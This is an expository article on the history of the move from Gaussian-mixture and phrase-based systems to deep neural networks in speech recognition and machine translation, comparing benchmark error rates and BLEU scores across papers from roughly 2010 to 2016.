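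The lowest error rate on Hub5'00 is 2.3%, which leaves very little room for measurable improvement, so the benchmark cannot show how far conversational recognition has advanced by 2026. Measuring that progress requires harder recordings with equally careful transcripts.

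## Voice search, YouTube and broadcast news, 2010–2012

Besides phone calls, Microsoft, Google and IBM tried deep networks on spoken searches, online videos and broadcast news. Hinton and colleagues compiled the results in 2012. Deep networks made fewer errors than Gaussian mixtures on every test, but the reductions were all smaller than the one-third achieved on Switchboard.

| Test | Speech used to train the network | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Errors removed | Old system adapted to the speaker? |
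|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% | No |
| Bing voice search | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% | No |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% | Yes |
| Broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% | Yes |

The Bing figures are the share of queries with at least one mistake, and the rest are word error rates.

### Spoken searches at Microsoft

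The Bing result came first. George Dahl of the University of Toronto began an internship at Microsoft in June 2010, according to Chang, and that summer he helped build the first deep network to succeed on a large-vocabulary task. In *Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition with Context-Dependent DBN-HMMs* (2011), Dahl, Yu and colleagues tested it on 12,758 requests for local businesses spoken into mobile phones, often over music or other voices.

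The requests averaged only 2.1 words. The team counted whole requests because users usually repeat everything when one word goes wrong, and because the spelling of business names varies. This choice hardly affects the comparison with other tests. If each word had the same independent chance of being wrong, the old system's word error rate would have been

1 − (1 − 0.362)^(1/2.1) ≈ 19%

and the network's about 16%, a reduction of 18% instead of 16%.

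Much of the gain came from changing what the network was trained to recognise. On the development recordings, the old Gaussian-mixture system got 34.5% of requests wrong. Networks that recognised the states of single phones, as the early TIMIT networks did, did worse, with error rates of 40.7% for one hidden layer and 35.8% for three. When the researchers instead gave a one-layer network the old system's 761 senones as targets, its error rate was 31.9%. Using five layers lowered this to 29.7%, and better labels for the training frames, with some retuning, lowered it to 28.2%. The one-layer network with senones therefore achieved about two fifths of the total gain. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2012) recall in *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Audio Indexing of Real-Life Data* that researchers had long assumed a network could not accurately tell thousands of senones apart.

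Training took about four days, even on a graphics processor that Dahl's team found about thirty times faster than an ordinary processor. That may be why they used only 24 of the 2,100 hours of speech that Microsoft had collected. The network got 30.4% of the test requests wrong, while an older recogniser trained on the full collection got 37.1% of the same requests wrong, so the network made 18% fewer errors. However, the older recogniser lacked discriminative training, and most of its extra transcripts were search results that users had accepted, which were right about 90% of the time. When later work doubled the network's training speech to 48 hours, its error rate fell to 28.3%.

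### How strong the old systems were

In *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) trained a network for Google's voice input on 5,870 hours of speech. Because people had transcribed little of the speech, the researchers used transcripts produced by Google's existing recogniser, keeping only those with high confidence scores. The network made 23% fewer errors than that recogniser, which had been trained on far more speech.

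This was not a matched comparison. The baseline had more data, but the network received the energy in each frequency band directly, while the Gaussian mixtures used a more processed description of the sound. On TIMIT, a similar change of input had lowered a deep network's error rate by 1.7 points. The two recognisers made partly different mistakes. Further training and combining the network with the old system reduced the WER from 12.3% to 11.8%.

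All the old systems in these comparisons, including the one on Switchboard, used discriminative training, so that can't explain why the gains differed between tests. Speaker adaptation is a more likely explanation. Deep networks removed 16–33% of the errors of unadapted systems, but only 7–9% of the errors of adapted ones. Five tests are too few to confirm this, especially since they differed in other ways. For example, Google's engineers gave most layers of the YouTube network only 1,000 units each to shorten training.

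Comparisons on a single set of recordings are more convincing. Li and colleagues tested a network for MAVIS, a Microsoft service that makes recorded speech searchable, on 54 hours of video that included legislative hearings, science talks and demonstrations of open-heart surgery. Without speaker adaptation, the network reduced the WER from 39.5% to 29.6%, a 25% reduction. The researchers then adapted the old system to each speaker and gave both systems extra vocabulary for each video. The old system's WER fell to 34.4% and the network's to 28.2%, so the reduction shrank to 18%. The network was not adapted to each speaker because the available method needed graphics processors that the service did not have. This probably made little difference, since Deng and colleagues note that speaker adaptation generally does little for deep networks.

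Discriminative training of the Gaussian mixtures also narrows their gap with the neural network. On Bing voice search, the network made 23% fewer errors than mixtures trained without discriminative training and 16% fewer than mixtures trained with it.

IBM's results on broadcast news show both effects step by step. In this experiment, IBM kept the Gaussian mixtures and used the network to produce their input, compressing its outputs into 40 numbers per frame. With 50 hours of training speech, the final WER was 17.5%, the same as for IBM's DNN-HMM. Each row of the table adds one refinement to those above it.

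| Refinement added | 50 hours: old inputs, network inputs | Errors removed | 430 hours: old inputs, network inputs | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs adapted to the speaker | 24.8%, 20.6% | 17% | 20.2%, 17.6% | 13% |
| Discriminative training of the inputs | 20.7%, 19.0% | 8% | 17.7%, 16.6% | 6% |
| Discriminative training of the mixtures | 19.6%, 18.1% | 8% | 16.5%, 15.8% | 4% |
| Mixtures adapted to the speaker | 18.8%, 17.5% | 7% | 16.0%, 15.5% | 3% |

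Discriminative training of the inputs, the kind of learned correction that IBM had used on phone calls in 2004, narrows the gap most. At 50 hours, it improved the old system by 4.1 points but the system with network inputs by only 1.6, apparently because the network had already learned much of the same correction. A laboratory could have reported a 17% improvement if it stopped after the first row, but 3% if it completed the standard procedure on 430 hours.

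Increasing the training speech from 50 to 430 hours also lowered the old system's final WER by 2.8 points, more than twice the 1.3 points gained by switching to the network at 50 hours. But IBM may have limited its network just when there was enough data for a larger one. The network distinguished only 384 groups of states at both sizes, while the Gaussian mixture system grew from 2,220 to 6,000 states. Li and colleagues found that their networks kept improving up to about 27,000 senones, whereas their mixtures did best with 11,000. Google's 23% gain with 5,870 hours also suggests that deep networks don't generally lose their advantage as data increase.

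### The missing earlier scores

The search and YouTube recordings came from the companies' own services, so other laboratories could not test their recognisers on them. Jaitly and colleagues give only one score for the old system on each of Google's tests. Without earlier dated scores, nobody can calculate how many years of progress the gains equalled.

It is possible to calculate how slow earlier progress would have had to be for each gain to equal ten years of it. For Google voice input, on a logarithmic scale, the rate is

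ln(16.0/12.3) / 10 ≈ 0.026

or 2.6% a year, before any deduction for elapsed time. The corresponding rates are 1.7% for Bing, 0.9% for YouTube and 0.7% for broadcast news. Error rates on phone calls had fallen by about 6% a year between 2000 and 2004, although the pace probably slowed afterwards.

Such slow progress seems unlikely for voice search, a young product that Google launched in November 2008 (Schalkwyk, 2010, *Google Search by Voice*). By 2011, larger language models alone had reduced its word errors by 8% (Chelba, 2011, *Voice Search Language Modeling*). At 2.6% a year, a reduction of that size would take more than three years.

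Zweig and Nguyen (2009), in *A Segmental CRF Approach to Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, started from the recogniser with an error rate of 37.1% and reached 35.0% on the same 12,758 Microsoft test requests by judging the evidence for a whole word at once instead of frame by frame. A related method in *From Flat Direct Models to Segmental CRF Models* (Zweig and Nguyen, 2010) reached 35.3%. Measured from the 35.0%, the deep network's gain was 4.6 points, or 13%, about twice the gain of the 2009 method. The 37.1% and 35.0% cannot be used to calculate a yearly rate of improvement, because they come from the same paper. The 37.1% recogniser was also a weaker starting point than it could have been, because the researchers had no discriminatively trained recogniser available.

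Unlike the voice search and YouTube tests, the broadcast news test used recordings from EARS, which were not private to one company. Hinton and colleagues call the DNN-HMM's 17.5% error rate the best result so far on that test for a system trained on 50 hours of speech. IBM's older system had already reached 16.0% with 430 hours, so the DNN-HMM did not set an overall record. Combining the old and new systems at 430 hours lowered the error rate to 15.0%, or 6% fewer errors than the old system alone.

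Google later announced its own error rates, but the series begins after the switch. VentureBeat's *Has Google's word error rate progress stalled* (2019) lists 23% for 2013, 8% for 2015 and 4.9% for 2017. On a logarithmic scale, errors fell by 53% a year in the first two years and 25% a year in the next two, faster than on Switchboard. Google gave no new figure at its developer conferences in 2018 or 2019. The 23% for 2013 is nearly twice the 12.3% that Google's researchers had reported for voice input in 2012. The two figures almost certainly come from different recordings, so the series can't be joined to the voice-input results.

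### Deep networks reach products

On 14 June 2012, Knies announced in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts* that Microsoft had put deep networks into its MAVIS service, and called this the first use of the method in a commercial speech product. Knies reported 10–20% fewer errors and about 30% less processing time than the best systems with Gaussian mixtures. Li and colleagues had tested two networks for MAVIS. The larger made 18% fewer errors than the old system with speaker adaptation but took about as long to run. The smaller made 15% fewer errors and took 30% less time, which suggests Microsoft's announcement described the smaller one. The time saved came partly from skipping speaker adaptation.

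Google followed within two months. In *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, a post of 6 August 2012, Vanhoucke (2012) told users of Jelly Bean, the new version of Android, that a neural network was probably recognising their speech. He reported an error reduction of "over 20%" and cited the paper by Jaitly and colleagues, so the figure presumably refers to the fall from 16.0% to 12.3%. Speed had been an obstacle because a deep network uses nearly all its weights for every frame. Hinton and colleagues report that a network needed 1.6 seconds of computing for each second of speech, too slow for live use. Storing the weights as 8-bit numbers and using faster processor instructions cut this to 0.21 seconds without loss of accuracy.

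Bing's voice search switched to deep networks later than MAVIS, although Microsoft had first shown the method's value on Bing recordings. In 2013, Knies announced in *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search* that the Windows Phone version now made 15% fewer word errors and ran twice as fast, partly because of deep networks. The same article calls the 16% reduction in Dahl's experiment "unprecedented". It may have been unprecedented for a change to one component, but BBN and its partner LIMSI had removed a larger share of their errors in a single year under EARS.

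Google Voice, which transcribes voicemail, kept the old method for longer. It had used Gaussian mixtures since its launch in 2009 and had only recently moved to recurrent networks when Beaufays (2015) described the change in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*. In September 2015, Google also replaced the 2012 networks in its voice search with new ones that used the training method with blank outputs that Graves had tested on TIMIT (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015, *Google voice search*). Slides from Google attribute a cut of more than 30% in word errors to neural networks, citing blog posts from August 2012 and August 2015. That figure may therefore include the effect of the later recurrent networks as well as the original replacement of Gaussian mixtures.

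## English–French translation, 2013–2015

Researchers tested the first neural translators on public data, so their results can be compared directly with those of older systems, unlike results from the private voice-search recordings. Most used the English–French test from the 2014 round of WMT, a yearly translation contest. The test has 3,003 news sentences, each with one human reference translation.

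The neural systems can be compared with two phrase-based scores. The baseline, with a BLEU score of 33.3, is the standard configuration of Moses, a free translation toolkit. *Edinburgh's Phrase-based Machine Translation Systems for WMT-14* (Durrani, Haddow and colleagues, 2014) describes the University of Edinburgh system that holds the record, 37.0. That system learned from 36 million sentence pairs, while the baseline and most of the neural systems used a selection of 12 million. The gap of 3.7 points between the two phrase-based systems is nearly as large as the neural systems' entire lead over the baseline by 2015.

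The contest's website lists Edinburgh at 35.8 for the same translations. The 1.2-point difference comes from how the scoring program separates words and punctuation before counting. The neural papers used the method that gives 37.0, so comparing their scores with the official 35.8 would exaggerate their lead.

### Neural components in the older systems

Neural networks were first used in translation as parts of statistical systems. They often did rescoring, in which the statistical system lists its best candidate translations for each sentence, commonly 1,000, and a network helps choose among them. *Neural Machine Translation* (2017), a textbook chapter, describes how networks were also used in phrase tables and the handling of word order. The early gains were small. Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, list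 four earlier efforts that added 0.2 to 0.6 points to their strongest baselines.

In *Recurrent Continuous Translation Models*, Kalchbrenner and Blunsom (2013) built a network that models whole sentences and trained it on only 144,953 sentence pairs. They used the 2009–2012 tests because the 2014 test did not exist yet. When they used the network to rescore lists of candidate translations from cdec, an older system, the result was almost as good as with cdec's own twelve scores, at 21.7 against 21.8 on the 2012 test. This was a modest achievement, because reducing cdec to one translation score and its language model lowered its result by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. The network could also translate unaided, but its first choice for "the patient is sick" was "le patient est insuffisante", roughly "the patient is inadequate", with the adjective in the wrong gender.

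In June 2014, Devlin's team at BBN, the company whose recogniser had led the EARS speech tests in 2003, got much larger gains from a neural network. The network scored each word of the translation using the three words before it and eleven words of the source sentence, centred on the corresponding source word. The team made the calculation about 10,000 times faster, so the network could guide the search for a translation instead of only rescoring the results. On informal Arabic web text, one such network added 1.6 points when it guided the search, compared with 0.3 when it only rescored.

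The main results come from a 2012 contest run by NIST. Each sentence in the contest has four reference translations, which raises BLEU, so the scores are not comparable with those from WMT.

| Language pair | Older system | Without the new networks | With them | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–English | Simple, a 2007 design | 43.4 | 49.7 | 6.3 |
| Arabic–English | BBN's full system | 49.8 | 52.8 | 3.0 |
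| Chinese–English | Simple, a 2007 design | 30.1 | 32.2 | 2.1 |
| Chinese–English | BBN's full system | 33.4 | 34.7 | 1.3 |

As in speech recognition, the gain is smaller over a stronger baseline. But BBN's full Arabic system, which included a neural language model that added 0.9 points, was already slightly better than the winner of the 2012 contest, an earlier BBN entry that scored 49.5. The three-point gain therefore improved on the record, unlike Microsoft's first Switchboard result.

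The simple system also allows a rough estimate of the earlier pace. From 43.4 for the 2007 design to 49.5 in 2012 is 1.22 points a year, so the 2014 result was

(52.8 − 49.5) / 1.22 − 2 ≈ 0.7 years

ahead of the trend. The same calculation for Chinese gives 2.2 years. BBN rebuilt the 2007 design for this experiment, and it may not have been the best of its time, in which case earlier progress was slower and the lead larger. But for the Arabic result to be ten years ahead, the best system of 2007 would have had to score about 48.1 on this test, nearly five points more than the rebuilt one.

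*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) describes a network that scored every entry in the phrase table. This raised the baseline score on the WMT test from 33.3 to 33.9, and adding a neural language model (LM) brought it to 34.6. Holger Schwenk, a co-author, gave a talk on 11 September 2014 called *Deep Learning for MT* (Schwenk, 2014), with the alternative title "From neural network LMs to fully neural MT systems ?" Three papers that month reported scores for fully neural systems.

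### Encoder and decoder

All three used two recurrent networks trained together, an encoder and a decoder. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) describes Google's version, which is the source of the figures below.

1. The system turns each English word into a list of 1,000 numbers, which it learns during training.
2. The encoder takes in these lists one at a time. After each word x_t it combines the new list with its previous state, h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1}), so the state carries information about every word so far.
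3. The state after the last word, 8,000 numbers in all, stands for the entire sentence. The encoder passes nothing else on.
4. The decoder starts from that state and gives a probability to each of 80,000 French words. The chosen word becomes its next input, and it continues until it produces an end-of-sentence marker.
5. A search program keeps up to twelve partial translations at each step, extends them all, and discards the least probable.

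The function f is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent unit with gates that control what it keeps and overwrites. Google stacked four LSTM layers. Reversing the order of the input English words raised the score from about 26 to 30.6, probably because this put the first English words closer to the first French words, which made the link between them easier to learn.

One such network scored 30.6, below the phrase-based baseline. Combining the predictions of five networks, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, raised the score to 34.8. Sutskever and his co-authors presented this as the first time a purely neural system had beaten a phrase-based baseline on a large translation task, and noted that it did not beat the best 2014 entry. When the same five networks rescored the baseline's 1,000 candidates per sentence, the score rose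 to 36.5, half a point short of the record.

### The bottleneck, and how attention removes it

In step 3, a five-word sentence and a fifty-word sentence must fit into the same quantity of numbers. *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) measured how this affected a smaller network, with a state of 1,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 30,000 words. The network scored 13.9 on the full test, against 33.3 for Moses, and 21.0 on sentences of 10 to 20 words, against 32.0. Its translations of long sentences were sometimes fluent but entirely wrong. A sentence about rules that keep cannabis businesses away from schools became a French sentence about children's rights and a blood-collection company.

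In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed the bottleneck of encoding the whole source sentence as a single fixed-length vector. They gave the decoder access to the source sentence for every word it generated, a mechanism they called attention.

1. Two encoders process the sentence, one forwards and one backwards. Joining their states at each word j gives a list h_j that describes the word in its surroundings. The system keeps all of these lists.
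2. Before writing word i, a small network compares the decoder's current state s_{i−1} with each h_j and gives a score e_ij for how relevant source word j is.
3. The formula that gave the TIMIT network its output probabilities turns these scores into weights α_ij that sum to one.
4. The decoder receives the weighted average c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j and uses it to choose the next word.

If three source words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the decoder draws mostly on one word but also uses its neighbours. This helps with "the man", which the network correctly translated as "l'homme", because the French article depends on the noun. The network learns the weights from the sentence pairs, along with its other parameters, without labels showing which words correspond.

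In a matched comparison, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8, and longer training brought it to 28.5. The network without attention lost accuracy rapidly as sentences grew longer, while the one with attention held steady even at fifty words or more. One test sentence defines a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention mistranslated the ending, so that the right depended on somebody's state of health.

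Google's networks, however, beat the older systems on this test without attention. They scored higher because they were larger, had a bigger vocabulary and were used as an ensemble.

### Rare words

The small vocabularies were harder to overcome. To assign a probability to one French word, the decoder must calculate a score for every word in its vocabulary, which took Google's system about 80 million multiplications per output word. Google used half of an eight-processor machine for this last step alone. Researchers therefore kept only the most frequent words and replaced all others with a single "unknown" marker.

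The 30,000 most frequent French words cover 94.6% of the words in the test, so a 24-word sentence contains on average more than one word that the network cannot produce. This lowers the BLEU score heavily, because one unknown word in the middle of a sentence keeps four four-word sequences from matching the reference translation. Moses led Bahdanau's network by almost five points on the full test, but on sentences without unknown words the network scored 36.2 and Moses 35.6. Phrase-based systems have little trouble with rare words, since a phrase table can hold a pairing that occurred only once or twice.

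In *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) trained a network to point to the words it could not translate. They used a word-alignment program, of the kind used to build phrase tables, to match English and French words in the training data. They then replaced each rare French word with a marker giving the relative position of its English match. The network learned to produce these markers, and afterwards a simple program looked up the English word in a dictionary or, if it wasn't there, copied it unchanged. One of their networks had translated "The ecotax portico in Pont-de-Buis" as "Le … de … à …", with a gap for each unknown word. With the markers, the program can find "écotaxe" in the dictionary and copy the place name.

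For a group of eight networks, this added 2.8 points with a 40,000-word vocabulary and 1.9 with an 80,000-word one. The group with the larger vocabulary, trained on all 36 million sentence pairs, scored 37.5, beating Edinburgh's record without using attention.

*On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation* (Jean, Cho and colleagues, 2014) enlarged the vocabulary to 500,000 words, which covers 99.3% of the words in the test set. The researchers divided the training data into parts and, within each part, compared the correct word only with other words that occur there, at most 50,000. When translating, the network chose among the most common words and a few likely translations of each source word, taken from an automatically built dictionary. Bahdanau's network, after further training, scored 30.0 BLEU. The larger vocabulary raised this to 32.7, and the small vocabulary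 plus a dictionary for unknown words raised it to 33.1. With the larger vocabulary, the dictionary for unknown words, and training data reshuffled between passes, one network scored 34.6 and a group of eight scored 37.2.

The systems that first passed the record thus still depended on word alignment, a product of statistical translation. Mi, Wang and Ittycheriah (2016), in *Vocabulary Manipulation for Neural Machine Translation*, also used statistical tools. They drew a small vocabulary for each sentence from a word-translation model or phrase collection and gained another point over Jean's system. Larger vocabularies did not eliminate errors in word choice. Nguyen and Chiang (2017), in *Improving Lexical Choice in Neural Machine Translation*, found that networks still chose words that suited the context but not the source, and gained up to 4.3 points by connecting the output more directly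 to the source words.

### When the scores crossed

The table puts the WMT 2014 results in order of first publication.

| First published | System | BLEU | Against the ordinary baseline (33.3) | Against the record (37.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Cho and colleagues, networks added to Moses | 34.6 | +1.3 | −2.4 |
| September 2014 | Cho and colleagues, one network | 13.9 | −19.4 | −23.1 |
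| September 2014 | Bahdanau and colleagues, one network with attention | 28.5 | −4.8 | −8.5 |
| September 2014 | Sutskever and colleagues, one network | 30.6 | −2.7 | −6.4 |
| September 2014 | The same, five networks | 34.8 | +1.5 | −2.2 |
| September 2014 | The same five, rescoring Moses | 36.5 | +3.2 | −0.5 |
| October 2014 | Luong and colleagues, eight networks, 12 million pairs | 36.9 | +3.6 | −0.1 |
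| October 2014 | The same method, 36 million pairs | 37.5 | +4.2 | +0.5 |
| December 2014 | Jean and colleagues, one network | 34.6 | +1.3 | −2.4 |
| December 2014 | The same, eight networks | 37.2 | +3.9 | +0.2 |

Fully neural systems passed the ordinary baseline in September 2014 and the record within months. The exact date of the 37.5 score is uncertain because the version of Luong's paper that contains it also cites Jean's December paper. Only groups of networks beat the record, and the best single network in the table scored 2.4 points below it.

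The September scores of 13.9 and 34.8 came from two laboratories working in parallel, so the difference between them is not a month's progress. The first laboratory trained a single network for less than five days on short sentences, while the second combined five much larger networks that each took about ten days to train on eight processors. The best score by any method rose only from 37.0 to 37.5, or from 35.8 to 36.6 with the contest's own scoring.

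Because the test was new in 2014, it has no earlier scores from which to calculate a rate of progress. For a half-point gain within a year to put the record ten years ahead, though, earlier progress would have had to be slower than

0.5 / 11 ≈ 0.05 points a year

which is hard to believe when BBN's Arabic scores had risen by more than a point a year. At the level of the record, the crossing was gradual. It did not end the improvement, since Google's 2016 system scored higher again on the same test.

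These results partly support the view that the gains credited to the later switch to neural translation were already under way. In September 2014, Google's five networks scored 36.5 when rescoring Moses output and 34.8 when translating alone. The hybrid gained 3.2 points over the ordinary baseline, compared with 4.2 for the best fully neural system. None of these experiments added networks to Edinburgh's stronger system. If the gain there had been half as large, as it was on BBN's stronger Arabic baseline, the hybrid would have scored about 38.6, more than any fully neural system in the table. A laboratory that already had good neural components therefore stood to gain little at first from dropping its phrase tables, while one still using plain phrase-based translation could gain around four points.

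Phrase tables and word counts would not have delivered the same improvement without neural networks. The gains in the hybrid systems also came from networks, and some of the builders of those systems already had a more complete replacement in mind. In June 2014 Devlin and colleagues named a new kind of translation program, built around a neural network, as a possible next step.

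## The annual WMT translation contest, 2006–2016

The English–French test of 2014 had no earlier scores because WMT, the contest it came from, uses new texts every year. For the same reason, the contest's yearly BLEU scores can't be joined into one series. The contest should still be useful for measuring how fast the older methods were improving, because it began in 2006, ten years before neural systems won most of it. To compare years, one group of researchers ran a single system on the texts of two different years, and another ran each year's systems on a single text.

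### How the contest works

The organisers publish training texts and then a set of news sentences for the teams to translate. They also collect translations from commercial online services, which appear under names such as online-A and online-B. Every entry gets a BLEU score, but people decide the official ranking. *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure in use since 2007. A judge sees a sentence, a human reference translation and the output of five systems, and ranks the five from best to worst. Each ranking yields ten pairwise comparisons. In 2013 the judges spent 361 hours making about 62,000 of these comparisons.

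A ranking shows which system won, but not by how much, and it can't show progress from year to year. If every team improved by the same amount between two contests, the ranking would stay the same.

BLEU scores from different years of the contest are not directly comparable, because the texts differ in difficulty. Graham and colleagues used one current system to translate the texts of the 2007 and 2012 contests in seven language directions. It averaged 41.5 BLEU on the 2007 texts and 30.0 on the 2012 texts. Because the system was the same, the difference of more than 11 points came from the texts. The winning entries' BLEU scores rose only from 25.6 to 27.7 over those five years.

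Czech–English is the most extreme case. The winner's BLEU score fell from 25.1 in 2007 to 22.4 in 2012, but human judges rated the 2012 translations almost ten points more fluent on a 100-point scale, even though the 2012 texts were apparently harder.

### The pace from 2007 to 2012

Graham and colleagues also measured progress with human ratings. Nearly a thousand people recruited online rated single translations on a sliding scale from 0 to 100 for fluency (how natural the text sounds) and adequacy (how much of the reference translation's meaning it conveys). The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations and discarded the work of anyone who didn't reliably mark these down, which left about 140,000 of the 220,000 ratings.

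They then corrected for the difficulty of the texts. The benchmark system's fluency rating was 5.9 points lower on the 2012 texts than on the 2007 texts, while the winners' rating rose by 4.5 points, so the estimated gain is 10.4 points. The table shows some of the translation quality results for the five years.

| Direction | Fluency, corrected | Adequacy, corrected | BLEU, uncorrected | BLEU, corrected |
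|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | +22.1 | +20.6 | −2.7 | +24.6 |
| German–English | +9.6 | +14.3 | +2.7 | +14.5 |
| English–Spanish | +12.4 | +11.8 | +6.2 | +15.7 |
| English–German | 0.0 | +2.9 | +2.6 | +7.5 |
| Average of all seven | +10.4 | +10.3 | +2.1 | +13.5 |

On average, human ratings improved by about two points a year. Corrected BLEU scores rose by 2.7 points a year, more than six times the 0.4-point rise in the uncorrected scores. Phrase-based translation therefore kept improving in these years, except perhaps from English into German.

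The correction may be too large. The 2007 texts and their translations had been public for years, so the developers of the benchmark system could have trained it on some of them. That would raise its scores on the 2007 texts and make the 2012 texts look harder than they were. The system scored 52.3 on the 2007 Czech–English text, more than twice the winner's score that year, which is high enough to make one suspect this happened. Without any correction, the average gains would be 4.5 points in fluency and 2.0 in adequacy, so the true pace probably lies between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

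### Edinburgh's systems on one fixed text

The University of Edinburgh entered the contest every year and kept its old systems' scores on a common test, the English–German text of the 2013 contest, so changes in difficulty from year to year don't affect the scores. Rico Sennrich, who worked on several of those systems, showed the results in a September 2016 talk, *Neural Machine Translation*. The score for 2017 comes from a talk he gave in April 2018, whose title also begins *Neural Machine Translation*.

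| Method | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | |
| Neural | | | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

The syntax-based systems were also statistical, but they built the grammatical structure of the German sentence as they translated, which helps with a language that often puts its verbs at the end. They gained 2.7 points in three years, more than twice as much as the phrase-based systems did. The neural score for 2015 comes from a University of Montréal network.

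Earlier progress looks slower if the syntax-based systems are left out. The 2018 talk, subtitled "Breaking through the Performance Ceiling", shows only the phrase-based and neural scores, and the phrase-based scores are nearly flat. In a 2016 tutorial, also called *Neural Machine Translation*, Luong, Cho and Manning ask whether phrase-based translation was "mined out". The question is fair for phrase tables, but the best statistical system of 2015 still scored 1.1 points higher than the best of 2014.

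### How well BLEU tracks human judgement

Even on a fixed text, BLEU scores may not be comparable between different kinds of system. The clearest evidence comes from rule-based systems, which translate with dictionaries and grammar rules written by linguists. In the 2016 English–German contest, the rule-based system PROMT scored 23.4 BLEU and Edinburgh's phrase-based system 28.4, but the judges ranked PROMT clearly higher. From English into Russian, PROMT had one of the lower BLEU scores, 22.3, but the organisers' overview of WMT 2016 calls it the winner "by a wide margin".

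*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) suggests that strong rule-based systems may explain why BLEU scores matched human judgments poorly on English and German for most of 2006–2012. The match improved as rule-based entries became rarer. A rule-based system probably loses BLEU points because it has not learned its wording from the same kind of news text as the reference translation, so it often expresses the right meaning in different words.

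Mathur and colleagues also compared BLEU with human ratings for 1,362 pairs of systems from the 2019 contest. When BLEU scores differed by a statistically significant margin of up to three points, judges found no reliable difference in quality in more than half of the pairs. For margins of three to five points, this happened in about a quarter. When the BLEU difference was not significant, judges preferred one system in half of the pairs. The results were similar among neural systems submitted by research teams, so differences between methods are not the only cause of the disagreement between BLEU and the judges.

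Even a high overall correlation can be misleading. BLEU's correlation with human ratings for English–German in 2019 was 0.97 across all 22 systems, but it fell to 0.81 when Mathur and colleagues removed two very poor ones. BLEU scored the two poor systems far below the rest, which is little evidence of how well it ranks the good ones.

By these standards, a single gain of two or three points on the Edinburgh test is weak evidence of better translation. Gains by the neural systems of 2015 and 2016 can also be checked against human judgements.

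### 2015: the first competitive neural entries

Montréal entered neural systems in the 2015 contest. Its English–German entry scored 24.9 and a syntax-based system scored 24.4, according to Wizwand's results page *Machine Translation on WMT English-German 2015 (newstest)*. From German to English, Montréal scored 27.6 and Edinburgh's phrase-based system scored 29.2, according to Wizwand's *Machine Translation on WMT'15 German-English (test)*. In a timeline of the field, Sennrich calls Montréal's 2015 systems competitive, which fits one narrow win and one clear loss. The low score of 18.9 on the 2013 text therefore probably comes from a simpler network than the one Montréal entered.

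A neural system won much more clearly the same year at IWSLT, a separate contest for translating speech. On TED talks translated from English into German, Luong and Manning's neural system scored 30.85 BLEU, and the next best system scored 26.18. The organisers also had people correct each translation with as few changes as possible and counted the changes per word. By this measure, the neural system's error rate was 16.2%, which was 26% lower than the runner-up's 21.8%.

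In 2016, Bentivogli and colleagues analysed the corrections to find out which kinds of error had become rarer. The table follows the summary in Sennrich's 2016 talk. The table's error rates were counted differently from the official ones and are higher.

| Type of correction | Phrase-based | Neural | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed, added or removed | 28.3% | 21.7% | 23% |
| The same, ignoring word endings | 23.2% | 18.7% | 19% |
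| Words moved | 3.5% | 1.5% | 57% |

The difference between the first two rows is a rough measure of wrong endings, such as a German adjective that doesn't agree with its noun. It fell about 40%, from 5.1 points to 3.0. Word order and grammar thus improved most and word choice less, as one would expect from a system that takes the whole sentence into account.

One of Sennrich's examples shows both what neural translation improved and what it got wrong. The German word "Schläger" can mean an attacker, a racket or a club. In a sentence about a man attacked for a second time, Edinburgh's phrase-based system wrote that he "was at the club". The neural system correctly wrote that he "was attacked again", but it translated "Schläger" as "racket", so the attack was "by the racket and another male person".

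### 2016: Edinburgh wins with neural systems

*Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) describes the neural systems Edinburgh entered in eight translation directions in 2016. The table compares each one with a leading statistical entry. The statistical entries are all phrase-based except the syntax-based one for English–German, and some may have contained small neural components. A range such as 2–5 means the judgements could not reliably separate a system from its neighbours.

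| Direction | Neural BLEU | Human rank | Statistical BLEU | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 25.8 | 1 | 23.6 (Johns Hopkins) | 3 |
| English–German | 34.2 | 1 | 30.6 (Edinburgh) | 3 |
| English–Romanian | 28.1 | 1–2 | 26.8 (Edinburgh) | 3–7 |
| English–Russian | 26.0 | 2–5 | 24.0 (Johns Hopkins) | 7–8 |
| Czech–English | 31.4 | 1 | 30.4 (Johns Hopkins) | 2 |
| German–English | 38.6 | 1 | 35.1 (Edinburgh) | 5–7 |
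| Romanian–English | 33.9 | 1–2 | 35.2 (Edinburgh) | 3 |
| Russian–English | 28.0 | 4–5 | 27.6 (US Air Force and MIT) | 6–7 |

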